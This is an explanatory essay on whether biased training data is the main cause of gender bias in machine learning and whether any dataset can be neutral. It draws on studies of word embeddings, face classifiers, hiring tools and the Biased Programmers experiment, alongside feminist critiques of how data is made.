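# Whether biased training data is the main cause of gender bias in machine learning, and whether any dataset can be neutral

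## What gender bias is, and what calling data its main cause could mean

Gender bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats, describes or serves people of different genders. Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that sorts job applications, for example, engineers collect thousands of old applications and their outcomes, and a statistical procedure finds which details went with which outcome. Such software now screens applicants, recognises voices, labels photographs and writes text, and researchers have found gender bias in many of these uses. A common explanation is that the examples were already biased. Critics reply that no dataset is neutral, or that the design and use of a system also add bias. Judging this dispute requires knowing where a gender difference can enter a system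 and what it would mean to call one of those places the main source.

### From records to decisions

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) follows a hiring program from start to finish. The firm first collects data in something like a spreadsheet, with a row for each person it hired in the past and columns for what their applications contained and how they performed. Somebody then has to choose the categories and the label, which is the outcome the program will predict. A manager may want "good workers", but the label has to be something the firm can record. A program that predicts how many arrests police recruits will make ranks different people highly from one that predicts their rapport with the neighbourhood. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, need no hand-made label in the first stage of training, because they learn to predict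 the next word, which is already in the text.

The builder next chooses a model and an objective. A model is at this point a family of mathematical functions with adjustable numbers in them, and the objective is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write out the most common one:

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the description of one example, yᵢ is its label and f(xᵢ) is the function's output. Training searches for the f with the smallest total. A function does well by reproducing the recorded labels, whether or not they were fair.

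Builders then test the function on examples they held back, because a function can memorise its training data and fail on anything new. If few of those examples are women, errors on women barely change the test score. Finally, someone acts on the output, often by setting a threshold above which an application goes forward.

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) go through the same sequence and find six sources of harm, three in making the data and three in building, testing and using the model. They object to the phrase "biased data" because it covers too many different problems to help anyone fix them.

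### The assumptions every learner needs

The word "bias" also has an older technical meaning in this field, which causes much confusion. Hellström and colleagues explain that infinitely many functions fit any given dataset perfectly, and most are useless because they only memorise it. A learning method therefore has to prefer some functions over others before it is given any data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in 1980, and researchers now call it inductive bias. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives a simple example. If a builder assumes that two quantities lie on a straight line, y = Ax + B, when the true relationship is y = x², the program will be inaccurate however much data it gets.

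Nothing in that example concerns women or men. The argument that bias is unavoidable because all learning requires it therefore holds for inductive bias, but it doesn't show that gender bias is unavoidable. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) makes a similar point about Mitchell's argument, which shows a system to be biased only in the very limited sense that it picks one of the conclusions the data alone would allow. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, attribute much of the confusion to people using "bias" sometimes as a neutral description and sometimes as an accusation.

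Inductive bias can still contribute to gender bias. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between women and men. If a model's builder assumes that one simple formula will work for everybody, the model may suit no group well, even if the training data contains equal numbers of people from each group.

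### Error gaps, stereotyped associations and unequal allocation

Gender bias takes at least three forms. The first is an error gap, where a system is wrong more often for one gender than another. For example, a ticket machine might mishear 4 in 100 spoken requests from men and 11 in 100 from women. The second is a stereotyped association, a learned link between a gender and a trait, object or occupation, as when a story-writing program makes nearly every engineer "he" and nearly every nurse "she". The third is unequal allocation of jobs, loans or advertisements, as when a bank's program approves Daniel's loan application and refuses an otherwise identical one from Danielle.

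Researchers often sort the resulting harms along the same lines. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), a study of recruitment software, lists harms of service quality, representation and allocation. How the three relate is less settled. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias, though recent results fit this claim poorly. If the claim were right, stereotypes would be the thing to measure.

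Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each of a few options so that other software can act on the top one. The test used 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and varied only the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six models gave the favourable answer a higher probability for women than for men. The average gap was small, at most 1.5 percentage points, and swapping a man for a woman changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 top answers. One of those five models, made by Perplexity, also took questions about which of two people fitted a gender stereotype, where the text gave no evidence either way. When it named a person, it named the stereotyped one 81% of the time. A model can therefore slightly favour women in decisions and still guess according to stereotypes,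 so a finding about one form of gender bias can't be assumed to hold for another.

Havinga's results also show that gender bias can disadvantage men. Non-binary people had an advantage over men about as large as women's, or larger. Many studies cannot detect an advantage for non-binary people because they compare only women with men. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models in German, reports this limit in its own method.

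### Three ways for data to be biased

Representation bias means that a group appears too rarely in a dataset, or only in some roles, for the dataset's purpose. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a proportional sample may contain too few of its members for a model to work reliably on them.

Historical bias occurs when data accurately records an unequal world. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would match the facts but might still reinforce a stereotype. Whether it counts as biased depends on the reference distribution, the gender proportions it is judged against, and counting chief executives doesn't determine what those proportions should be. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a workplace so hostile to women that they produce less. A program would correctly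 predict low output for the next woman the firm hires, but it could not show what would happen if the firm became less hostile.

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome or category is a distorted measure of what the system is meant to predict. When the symptom is self-reported pain, doctors miss or misdiagnose women's conditions more often than men's, so a recorded diagnosis is a poor label for having the condition, especially for women.

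The difference determines which remedy will work. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. Her colleague has a program that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and it rates women lower. He also collects more women's records, but nothing changes because the new records contain the same biased ratings. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) concludes that fairness research has put too much emphasis on underrepresented groups, and that other flaws in data can do more damage.

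### A skewed record, worked through

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have applied to a firm, and half of each group were qualified. The managers hired only qualified applicants, but did not treat qualified men and women equally. Suppose also that a skills test identifies the qualified applicants perfectly. A program receives each applicant's gender and test result, and is trained to predict the label "hired".

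| | Qualified applicants | Hired | Program's score for a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Women | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |

The model learns these scores because training minimizes squared error. Among qualified women the labels are 20 ones and 30 zeros, so giving them all a score s produces a total error of 20(1 − s)² + 30s². The error is smallest, at 12, when s = 0.4, the rate at which the firm hired them. Giving them the men's score of 0.8 would treat the two groups equally but raise the error to 20, so training moves the model away from equal treatment.

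If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, all 50 qualified men get interviews and none of the women do. The managers had hired women at half the men's rate, so the gender pattern is stronger in the program's output than in its training data. This is called bias amplification, and here the threshold caused it.

Doubling the number of women in the record would not raise their score, since 40 hired out of 100 is still 0.4. If the gender column were deleted, every qualified applicant would score 0.6 (60 hired out of 100) and pass. But if another column tracks gender closely, such as membership of a women's sports club, the program can use it to reproduce the gap between men and women, a risk Kleinberg and colleagues also raise.

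Whether this record has historical or label bias depends on the program's purpose. The record is an accurate account of whom the firm hired, but as a measure of who could do the job, it is wrong about 30 women and 10 men.

A program trained on biased records does not necessarily learn the same bias. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) consider programs trained to predict job performance, which a firm can observe only for people it hired. Suppose that 20 of the 50 qualified applicants of each gender are outstanding, and that managers can sense this in conversation, although the data doesn't record it. Managers who set a higher bar for women hire only the 20 outstanding women, but they hire 40 men, 20 outstanding and 20 ordinary. A program trained on these hires to predict outstanding work will score women 1.0 and men 0.5, so it will favour the group the managers held to a higher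 standard.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that, in their model, the more biased the managers are against a group, the more the program favours it. If the program predicts the hiring decision instead of performance, or counts everyone the firm rejected as a poor performer, it inherits the managers' bias. The proof assumes that the firm measures performance without bias, which is a strong assumption when the same managers write the reviews. Their simulation used data on race in New York police searches, so the result for women in hiring is only theoretical. It still refutes the idea that biased data *must* produce a program with the same bias.

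### What "main cause" could mean

Someone who calls data the main cause of gender bias may mean that data predicts most of the variation in bias, that changing the data would remove the bias, or that data is the best place to intervene. People easily confuse these claims, but each can be true while the others are false.

To test the claim about prediction, researchers compare many models, or many occupations within one model, and measure how much of the difference in bias goes along with differences in the data. The result depends on how much the data varies. If ten photo-labelling models all learned from the same collection, with hardly any women in offices, data would predict none of the difference between them, but a better collection might still reduce the bias in all ten. Geneticists have had the same argument about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with variation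 in genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* traces much of the debate to a 1974 paper by the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that dividing up variance this way can't show how much genes contribute. Prediction can also overstate the role of data. A dataset and a model's later training may both reflect the same society, and the bias would then match the data even if the later training had caused it.

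The claim about removal is about what would happen if the data were changed. *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott, 2012) defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with the cause as it is, minus the outcome with a stated alternative in its place and everything else the same. Applying this definition to data requires choosing an alternative, such as data split evenly between women and men or data that matches their actual shares in each occupation. Different choices can give different strengths.

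Northcott also warns against picturing causal credit as a pie of fixed size. In the hiring example, a record in which managers had hired 40 of the 50 qualified women would let all 50 through. So would the old record with the threshold at 0.3. Either change ends the exclusion completely, which makes the data fully responsible and the threshold fully responsible too. Proof that design matters is therefore no proof that data does not. (The lower threshold would leave the scores themselves at 0.8 and 0.4, so the verdict also depends on which difference one wants to explain.)

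Some philosophers would stop ranking causes. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) shows that rival measures of "more of a cause" disagree. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire that a careless smoker might otherwise have started. Oxygen ranks higher on how necessary each cause was, and lightning ranks higher on how close each came to being sufficient. The paper advises naming the quantity one cares about. However, its objection applies to single events, and it finds it plausible that one *type* of cause can be stronger than another across a population, as with smoking and obesity as causes of heart disease. "Biased data is a stronger cause than model design in today's systems" is a claim of that type, so the objection doesn't rule it out, provided the speaker names the measure.

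The best place to intervene depends on cost, side effects and who controls what. Jev, one of the models Havinga tested, runs on the same weights (its learned numbers) for every customer, and its maker does not adjust it with customers' data. A firm that buys it can change the question, the threshold or the human review, but not the training data, wherever the bias came from. Changing the data can also remedy a fault in the model. Suresh and Guttag note that when a single formula fits women and men badly, a builder can sometimes transform the data to suit the formula.

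Another disagreement is partly about what to call the same mistake. A person chose the "hired" column in the dataset as the label. Kleinberg and colleagues treat that as a human design decision, but someone else could just as fairly call the result biased data.

Studies that compare gender proportions in a dataset with a model's output help show whether the data predicts the model's bias. Experiments that change the data and retrain the model help show whether changing the data would remove the bias, as do studies of what later training adds or hides. Only a comparison of remedies at different stages, including their drawbacks, can show where it is best to intervene.

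## The view that biased data is the main cause

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the best-known statement of this view in June 2020. He was responding to a case involving race, but his argument applies to gender too.

Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many sharp faces look the same when shrunk to a few pixels, so the program has to pick one. It searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator, can draw until it finds one that matches the pixelated photograph when shrunk. When a user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it drew a white man. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that it also drew Muhammad Ali as white and gave Asian women white features.

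LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" in a Twitter exchange that The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, later reprinted. He was discussing an image generator that had learned from Flickr photographs of mainly white people. If exactly the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, he said, everyone in its images would look African.

LeCun was probably right about PULSE. The paper that introduced the program, *PULSE* (2020), explains that it has no training of its own and depends on a generator trained on that Flickr collection. Its makers had tested it on celebrity photographs, almost 90% of which showed white people, so the test could easily miss the fault. *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models* (2020) came close to running LeCun's Senegal experiment, using a method that redraws a face in the style of a chosen dataset. When faces from the Flickr collection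 were redrawn to match celebrity pictures, they had more make-up, fewer wrinkles and less variety in age and skin.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led AI ethics research at Google, objected to LeCun's statement. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," she wrote, and pointed him to a tutorial she had just given. According to VentureBeat, she argued in the tutorial that fairness also depends on society and on how people use the technology against marginalised groups. LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he still held that data was the primary source in most modern systems. Much of the quarrel that followed was about his tone towards Gebru, and the two agreed more about the causes of bias than the quarrel suggested.

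LeCun ranked data first because engineers had changed how they build these systems. They used to design a model's features by hand. Features are the properties of the input that the model uses to make its prediction, and the engineers' assumptions influenced which ones they chose. Somebody writing a CV screener might have made it count unbroken years of employment, which would mark down women who had taken maternity leave. A deep neural network instead receives the raw words or pixels and works out its own features from the examples. Nothing in its general design refers to women or men, so it has to learn anything about gender from the data. LeCun argued that choosing one standard network over another will not bias a system towards people of a certain type.

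LeCun's argument explains well where information about gender enters a system, but it is weaker on how large the resulting difference will be. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher in the exchange, said that a system trained on the whole American population to minimise average error would make almost everyone look white, while a different objective might make more people look Black. He gave no experiment, but his general point holds. A network with no reference to gender in its design can still fit rare examples well or badly, depending on what it is trained to minimise. LeCun's argument also covers only systems that take raw input, and many programs that score loans or job applications still use data columns that somebody chose.

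People who hold this view are usually optimistic that the bias can be fixed. In a 2019 newspaper article, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued that discrimination by algorithms is easier to discover and fix than discrimination by people. LeCun shared the article with the comment "Bias in data can be fixed," according to Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI*. He preferred to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. One critic answered that balancing the examples is itself an algorithmic choice.

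### Stereotypes in word vectors

Much of the early evidence for this view came from word embeddings. An embedding gives every word a vector, or list of numbers. A program computes these numbers from how often words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Nobody writes anything about gender into the program, which makes embeddings close to the situation LeCun described.

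Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, measured how near two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

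Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "he" at (0.8, 0.6), "she" at (0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" at (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The cosine is 0.94 for "nurse" and "she" and 0.80 for "nurse" and "he". The stereotyped association is the difference between them, 0.14. Closeness to "she" alone doesn't show bias, since nurses are people and "nurse" is fairly close to "he" as well.

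The real embedding was trained on Google News articles and had 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose it partly because it was popular, and noted that one might expect little gender bias in text written largely by professional journalists. They ranked occupations along the line from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. They also generated analogies by subtracting vectors. "Man" minus "woman" was roughly "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", which is the analogy in the paper's title. Ten crowd workers in the United States judged each analogy, and at least half of them called pairs such as nurse and surgeon stereotyped.

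The embedding places "nurse" nearer to "female" because it draws on all the other words that surround "nurse" across the whole collection. Counting obvious phrases would give the opposite result. In ordinary text "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers leave common assumptions unsaid. This complicates the claim that the data is biased. The pattern does come from the text, but someone who audited the text by counting such phrases could miss it or get it backwards.

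In 2017 the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan and her colleagues turned such comparisons into a standard test. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, they adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people pair words. In place of reaction times, the new test used similarities between vectors. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. The score for a single name w is

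s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with A) − (average cosine of w with B)

and the effect size compares the two sets of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

If men's names average 0.10, women's names average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d is 1.6, a large value. Because d is a ratio, it would still be 1.6 if all three numbers were ten times smaller, even though the vectors would then barely differ. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also reports that later work proved that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test is better evidence of an association's direction than of its strength.

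*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) summarizes the main gender result, that career words lay closer to male names and family words to female names. Caliskan's team used an embedding trained on 840 billion words and, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), also compared it with official American employment figures. The more women worked in an occupation, the closer its name lay to female words, with a correlation of 0.90.

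That correlation suggests historical bias, since the text seems to reflect fairly accurately who did which job. It does not by itself show that the text caused the association, because the team compared the vectors with the labour market, not with the gender proportions in the text. Studies linking web data directly to a model's output came later.

A stronger reason to blame the text is that the pattern hardly depended on the algorithm. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found similar gender patterns in embeddings that two different algorithms had produced from Wikipedia, general web pages, Twitter and Google News. If a quirk of one algorithm were responsible, the other should have produced different patterns. But both algorithms learn from which words appear near each other, so the comparison can't rule out that this shared approach contributes to the bias.

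The career and family pattern has since appeared in generated images. When UC Santa Cruz researchers tested the image generator Stable Diffusion, it produced more men for "career" and more women for "family", according to the University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem*. These results resemble those of the older word test and are consistent with the data view, but the images alone cannot show where the association came from.

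### Faces and job applications

While embeddings illustrate stereotyped associations, the classic example of error gaps is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Averaging over all faces would have hidden most of this gap, as would comparing women with men without considering skin colour.

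In a 2019 follow-up audit, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that all three companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by between about 18 and 30 percentage points. According to Axios, companies did this mostly by gathering more data from underrepresented groups, "sometimes in shady ways". Cases like this make the data view persuasive, because auditors found a gap, the companies collected the missing examples, and the gap shrank within about a year.

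It was not a controlled experiment, however. The auditors could see only the programs' answers, so they could not separate the effect of new photographs from that of anything else the companies had changed. Adding more photographs of non-binary people would also not stop the programs from misclassifying them, because the only possible answers were "male" and "female".

Amazon's recruiting tool is the most cited case of unequal allocation, but the public knows much less about it than retellings suggest. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that Amazon had built and then abandoned an experimental program to rate job applicants. The program had learned from CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers made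 it neutral towards those terms but could not be sure that it would not mark CVs down for others. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The usual explanation, that the program marked women down because most of the CVs came from men, is an inference, and it is incomplete. If women had applied rarely but succeeded as often as men, the word "women's" would not have predicted success or failure, and the program would not have learned to subtract points for it. There must have been another cause. Amazon may have hired women at a lower rate, which would be label bias if the purpose was to find good engineers. Or the engineers may have built the program to score resemblance to past applicants, in which case any unusual word would count against a CV, and much of the fault would lie in the design. Amazon published neither the data nor the model, so outsiders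 cannot tell.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* argues that a program trained on biased hiring decisions can remove their bias, rather than reproduce it as Amazon's did, if the decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent screeners sometimes let through candidates of a kind they usually reject, and the program can learn from how those candidates do. If the screeners are consistent, the program has no such examples and will copy their bias or make it worse. In the paper's field experiment with white-collar jobs, candidates chosen with the help of machine learning were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer. Most of the improvement came from non-traditional candidates whom earlier screeners had judged inconsistently. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal produces a similar result in a different way.

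### Splitting an error gap into three parts

The cases so far leave open how anyone could tell, for a particular system, whether the data or the model is at fault. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to do this for error gaps. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and training a model on each. A group's expected error then has three parts:

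error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded facts about a person don't settle the outcome. Bias, in this formula, is a technical term for how far the typical trained model falls short of that best one, usually because its form is too rigid. Variance is the error that comes from the luck of the draw, as models trained on different samples give different answers. The gap between two groups splits in the same way:

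gap = |(difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)|

Some invented numbers show how the formula works.

| Source of error | Men | Women | Difference | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Recording more about each person |
| Bias | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.10 | More examples, especially of women |
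| Total | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | |

In this case, a new model would do little to narrow the gap, while better data could close it completely. Better data can reduce two of the three parts, since more rows reduce variance and more columns can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have equal errors across them unless it gets additional information or makes avoidable mistakes. Forcing the error rates together without better data lowers accuracy, often by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which they argue would be unethical in medicine.

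Their clearest gender result comes from predicting book ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, using the text of readers' reviews. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The average squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. Adding reviews of both kinds in the same proportion lowered both errors, but the difference remained. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that number until the two were equal. The error on women's books fell far below the error on men's. Collecting more reviews of women's books could therefore remove the gap, though equal numbers of reviews did not produce equal errors.

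Chen and colleagues used American census records, without gender as an input, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who earned that much and 39% of the men. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut this difference by 40%, but the researchers estimated that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. A possible reason is that the recorded facts explain male managers' salaries better than female managers', in which case more detailed job categories might help more than records of more people.

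The decomposition is probably the most careful argument for the data view, but it deals with having too few examples and too few facts about each person, and sets aside historical bias in the labels. The method counts an error whenever the model disagrees with the record, so if managers have rated women unfairly, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly has no error gap. Variance also depends on the model as well as the data. Chen and colleagues note that unequal sample sizes cause harm in combination with a model flexible enough to fit chance patterns, so a simpler model may narrow the same gap, at the risk of more statistical bias.

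### Four hundred engineers and two kinds of data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Columbia University (2020) tested the data view by experiment. They had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. About four fifths of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers hired online. The scores came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 people who were not in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

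Chance decided which of four groups an engineer joined:

- The first received training data with realistic sample selection problems.
- The second received data without those problems.
- The third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short jargon-free paper on how to correct for sample selection.

Sample selection means that the people in a dataset are not representative of the population. The plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the flawed set as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. If such a sample holds mainly men who scored well and women who scored badly, a program will learn to expect less of women, even though every score is correct. All four groups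 faced the same representative test, as happens when a firm trains a program on whatever records it has and then uses it on everybody.

The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with people's actual scores, which were available for everyone, so the results did not depend on a manager's opinion. They also ran an audit using pairs of candidates, included in the 20,000, who were identical except for gender. Any difference between the two predictions in a pair was due to gender alone.

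Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. In their published summary, they don't quantify "most", but they attribute a third of the benefit of better data to how the engineers responded to it. Engineers with good data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards for accuracy, which the researchers had also varied at random. Extra work achieves more when the data is good, so people put in more hours.

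Whether to count the third of the improvement that came from extra effort depends on the question. An organisation deciding whether to pay for better data should count it, because replacing the data also produced the extra effort. An estimate of how much bias passes straight from the data into a program should include only the other two thirds. Klein (2020), reporting in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* on a talk Cowgill gave at MIT, similarly says that data accounted for more of the bias, but that programmers mattered too, because data, effort and incentives strengthen one another.

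The evidence gave little support to the simplest form of the rival theory, that biased programmers write biased programs. Engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or showed little implicit bias about gender and careers in a psychological test wrote programs no less biased than other engineers' programs. The mix of engineers still affected accuracy. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions preserved those mistakes, whereas averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's cancelled some out.

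Advice had mixed results. The plain reminder made programs more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance, with little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most did not understand it, and they wrote worse programs than people given only the reminder. Engineers could therefore correct for flawed data, but few managed to, which is a point in favour of fixing the data first.

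This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the data at random. It is also stronger than LeCun's argument required. He accepted that human choices about features can bring bias into systems that work from columns of facts about people, but the data still mattered most for these engineers, who worked from such columns.

The experiment, however, tested only one kind of data problem, a badly selected sample, which is a form of representation bias. It compared this with the influence of the programmers, including who they were, what they knew and how hard they worked. The labels were scores on a standardised test, so the results provide little evidence about biased performance reviews or text that accurately describes an unequal world. The researchers set the same task, label and test for everyone, so the experiment could not compare the effects of those design choices with the effect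 of the data. The measured effect of the data would also have been smaller if the flawed sample had been less skewed.

The engineers in the second group had a sample that represented a known population and a test drawn from that same population, which few builders have. "Better data" therefore had a definite meaning for them. For a collection of web pages or photographs, someone would first have to decide what it should represent.

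## The view that no dataset is neutral

Many critics of the data view, mostly from the humanities, feminist philosophy and the social study of technology, start from that decision about what a dataset should represent. They argue that before any dataset exists, somebody has to choose what to record, how to sort it and whom to leave out. An engineer who replaces a biased dataset then gets one that reflects different choices and is not neutral either. But people use the slogan "no dataset is neutral" for claims of very different strength, and some of these are consistent with the idea that data is the main cause of gender bias.

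### How data gets made

In their introduction to *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), a collection of essays on how different disciplines have made their data, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that data does not exist before someone interprets it, although the word comes from the Latin for "things given". Somebody has to pick out part of the world and treat it as data before anyone can collect it. They compare this with photography. A photographer decides where to stand, where to point the camera and when to shoot, which early admirers overlooked when they thought that light made the picture without any artist.

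Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein show what can happen when people forget this in *The Numbers Don't Speak for Themselves*, a chapter of *Data Feminism* (2020). In April 2014 the armed group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 young women from a school in Chibok, Nigeria. The news site FiveThirtyEight then reported that there had been more than 3,608 kidnappings of young women in 2013 alone, using figures from GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports. The site had to retract its article because it had treated news reports as separate crimes. GDELT had recorded the thousands of stories about Chibok as hundreds of kidnappings on a single day.

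A program trained on those figures to predict where women are in danger would partly learn which places journalists covered. This is label bias. To address it, D'Ignazio and Klein recommend finding out who collected the data, how and why.

### Knowledge from a standpoint

The philosophical argument behind this is older. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked what she called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. An insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera each organise what they take in, so neither gives an unmediated picture. People also know the world from a particular body, place and training. Haraway concluded that they become more objective by acknowledging the position they see from, because others can then hold them to account for their claims.

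A firm's personnel file, for example, records what managers thought worth writing down, so a woman who left because a colleague harassed her may appear in it only as "resigned". Someone who started from her experience would notice that the file should also record why people leave. Haraway thought there were good reasons to prefer the viewpoints of people with little power, since such people are less likely to mistake the official account for the whole truth. But she warned against romanticising those viewpoints, and denied that anyone sees accurately just by belonging to a group.

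D'Ignazio and Klein turned these ideas into working principles. *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024), a paper on accessibility research, reprints them in full. D'Ignazio and Klein write that data is the product of unequal social relations, and that analysts need to know about those relations to be accurate. They hold that the most complete knowledge comes from combining several perspectives, with priority for local, Indigenous and first-hand ones. They also ask analysts to challenge the division of people into two genders.

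### What talk of bias leaves out

Some critics object to the word "bias" itself. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, begin with a case from 2015, when Facebook's software did not recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as real and cancelled their accounts. An engineer might say that the training data contained too few such names and add more. Miceli and colleagues accept this diagnosis but call it insufficient, because it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

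They make the same argument about annotators, the people paid to label data. Many researchers treat annotators' personal opinions as a source of bias and try to correct for them. Miceli and colleagues interviewed annotators in Argentina, who earned about $1.80 an hour, and in Venezuela, where one worker had a pension worth about a dollar a month. Clients and managers give these workers instructions on which categories to use, and a platform may ban anyone who doesn't follow them. An annotator who labels a face "female" may be applying the client's idea of gender more than their own.

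The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made a related argument in 2021, which the bioethicist Melissa McCradden summarises in *Five views on the foundations of data science* (Kristal, McCradden and colleagues, 2026). Birhane argues that looking for bias, trying to remove it and simply modelling the patterns in the data are all choices that reflect values, whereas people who talk of "fixing" bias assume that there is one correct answer to restore. Hanna (2022) likewise says in *Beyond Bias* that calls for more representative data fail to address problems with the categories and with how companies use cheap online labour.

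In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) reports that the communications scholar Mike Ananny goes further. Ananny served on a university task force that found that software for supervising online exams made more errors with darker-skinned students. One could blame the training data, the assumption that every student has a quiet room, or a business model that relies on large classes. Johnson, who also mentions Amazon's recruiting tool, concludes that people create such problems by how they describe them.

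That is partly right. Where people locate a fault affects who is expected to fix it, and any of several changes might remove it. But an experiment could settle whether training the software on other photographs would reduce the errors, whatever people call the problem.

### Building a set of faces

A team might want thousands of labelled photographs to train a program that guesses people's gender from their faces. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019) divides the work of making such a dataset into collecting images, ordering the categories and attaching labels. Each stage involves decisions that suit some people better than others.

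The team first needs a source of photographs. Celebrity photographs are plentiful and well lit, but they overrepresent people who look like celebrities, as PULSE's developers found. Social media shows more ordinary faces, but only of people who post in public. Passport photographs would include people who avoid social media, but those people provided them for another purpose.

Researchers often use photographs "without consent or awareness of image owners", as Birhane writes in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). This is easy and favours the builder. Asking permission protects the people in the pictures, but it also changes who is in the set. Suppose a team asks 10,000 people, 200 of whom are trans (their gender differs from the one recorded at birth). If 80% of the others agree but only 40% of the trans people do, perhaps because they have more to lose if someone recognises them, the set will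 contain 7,840 of the others and 80 trans people, and the trans share will fall from 2% to about 1%.

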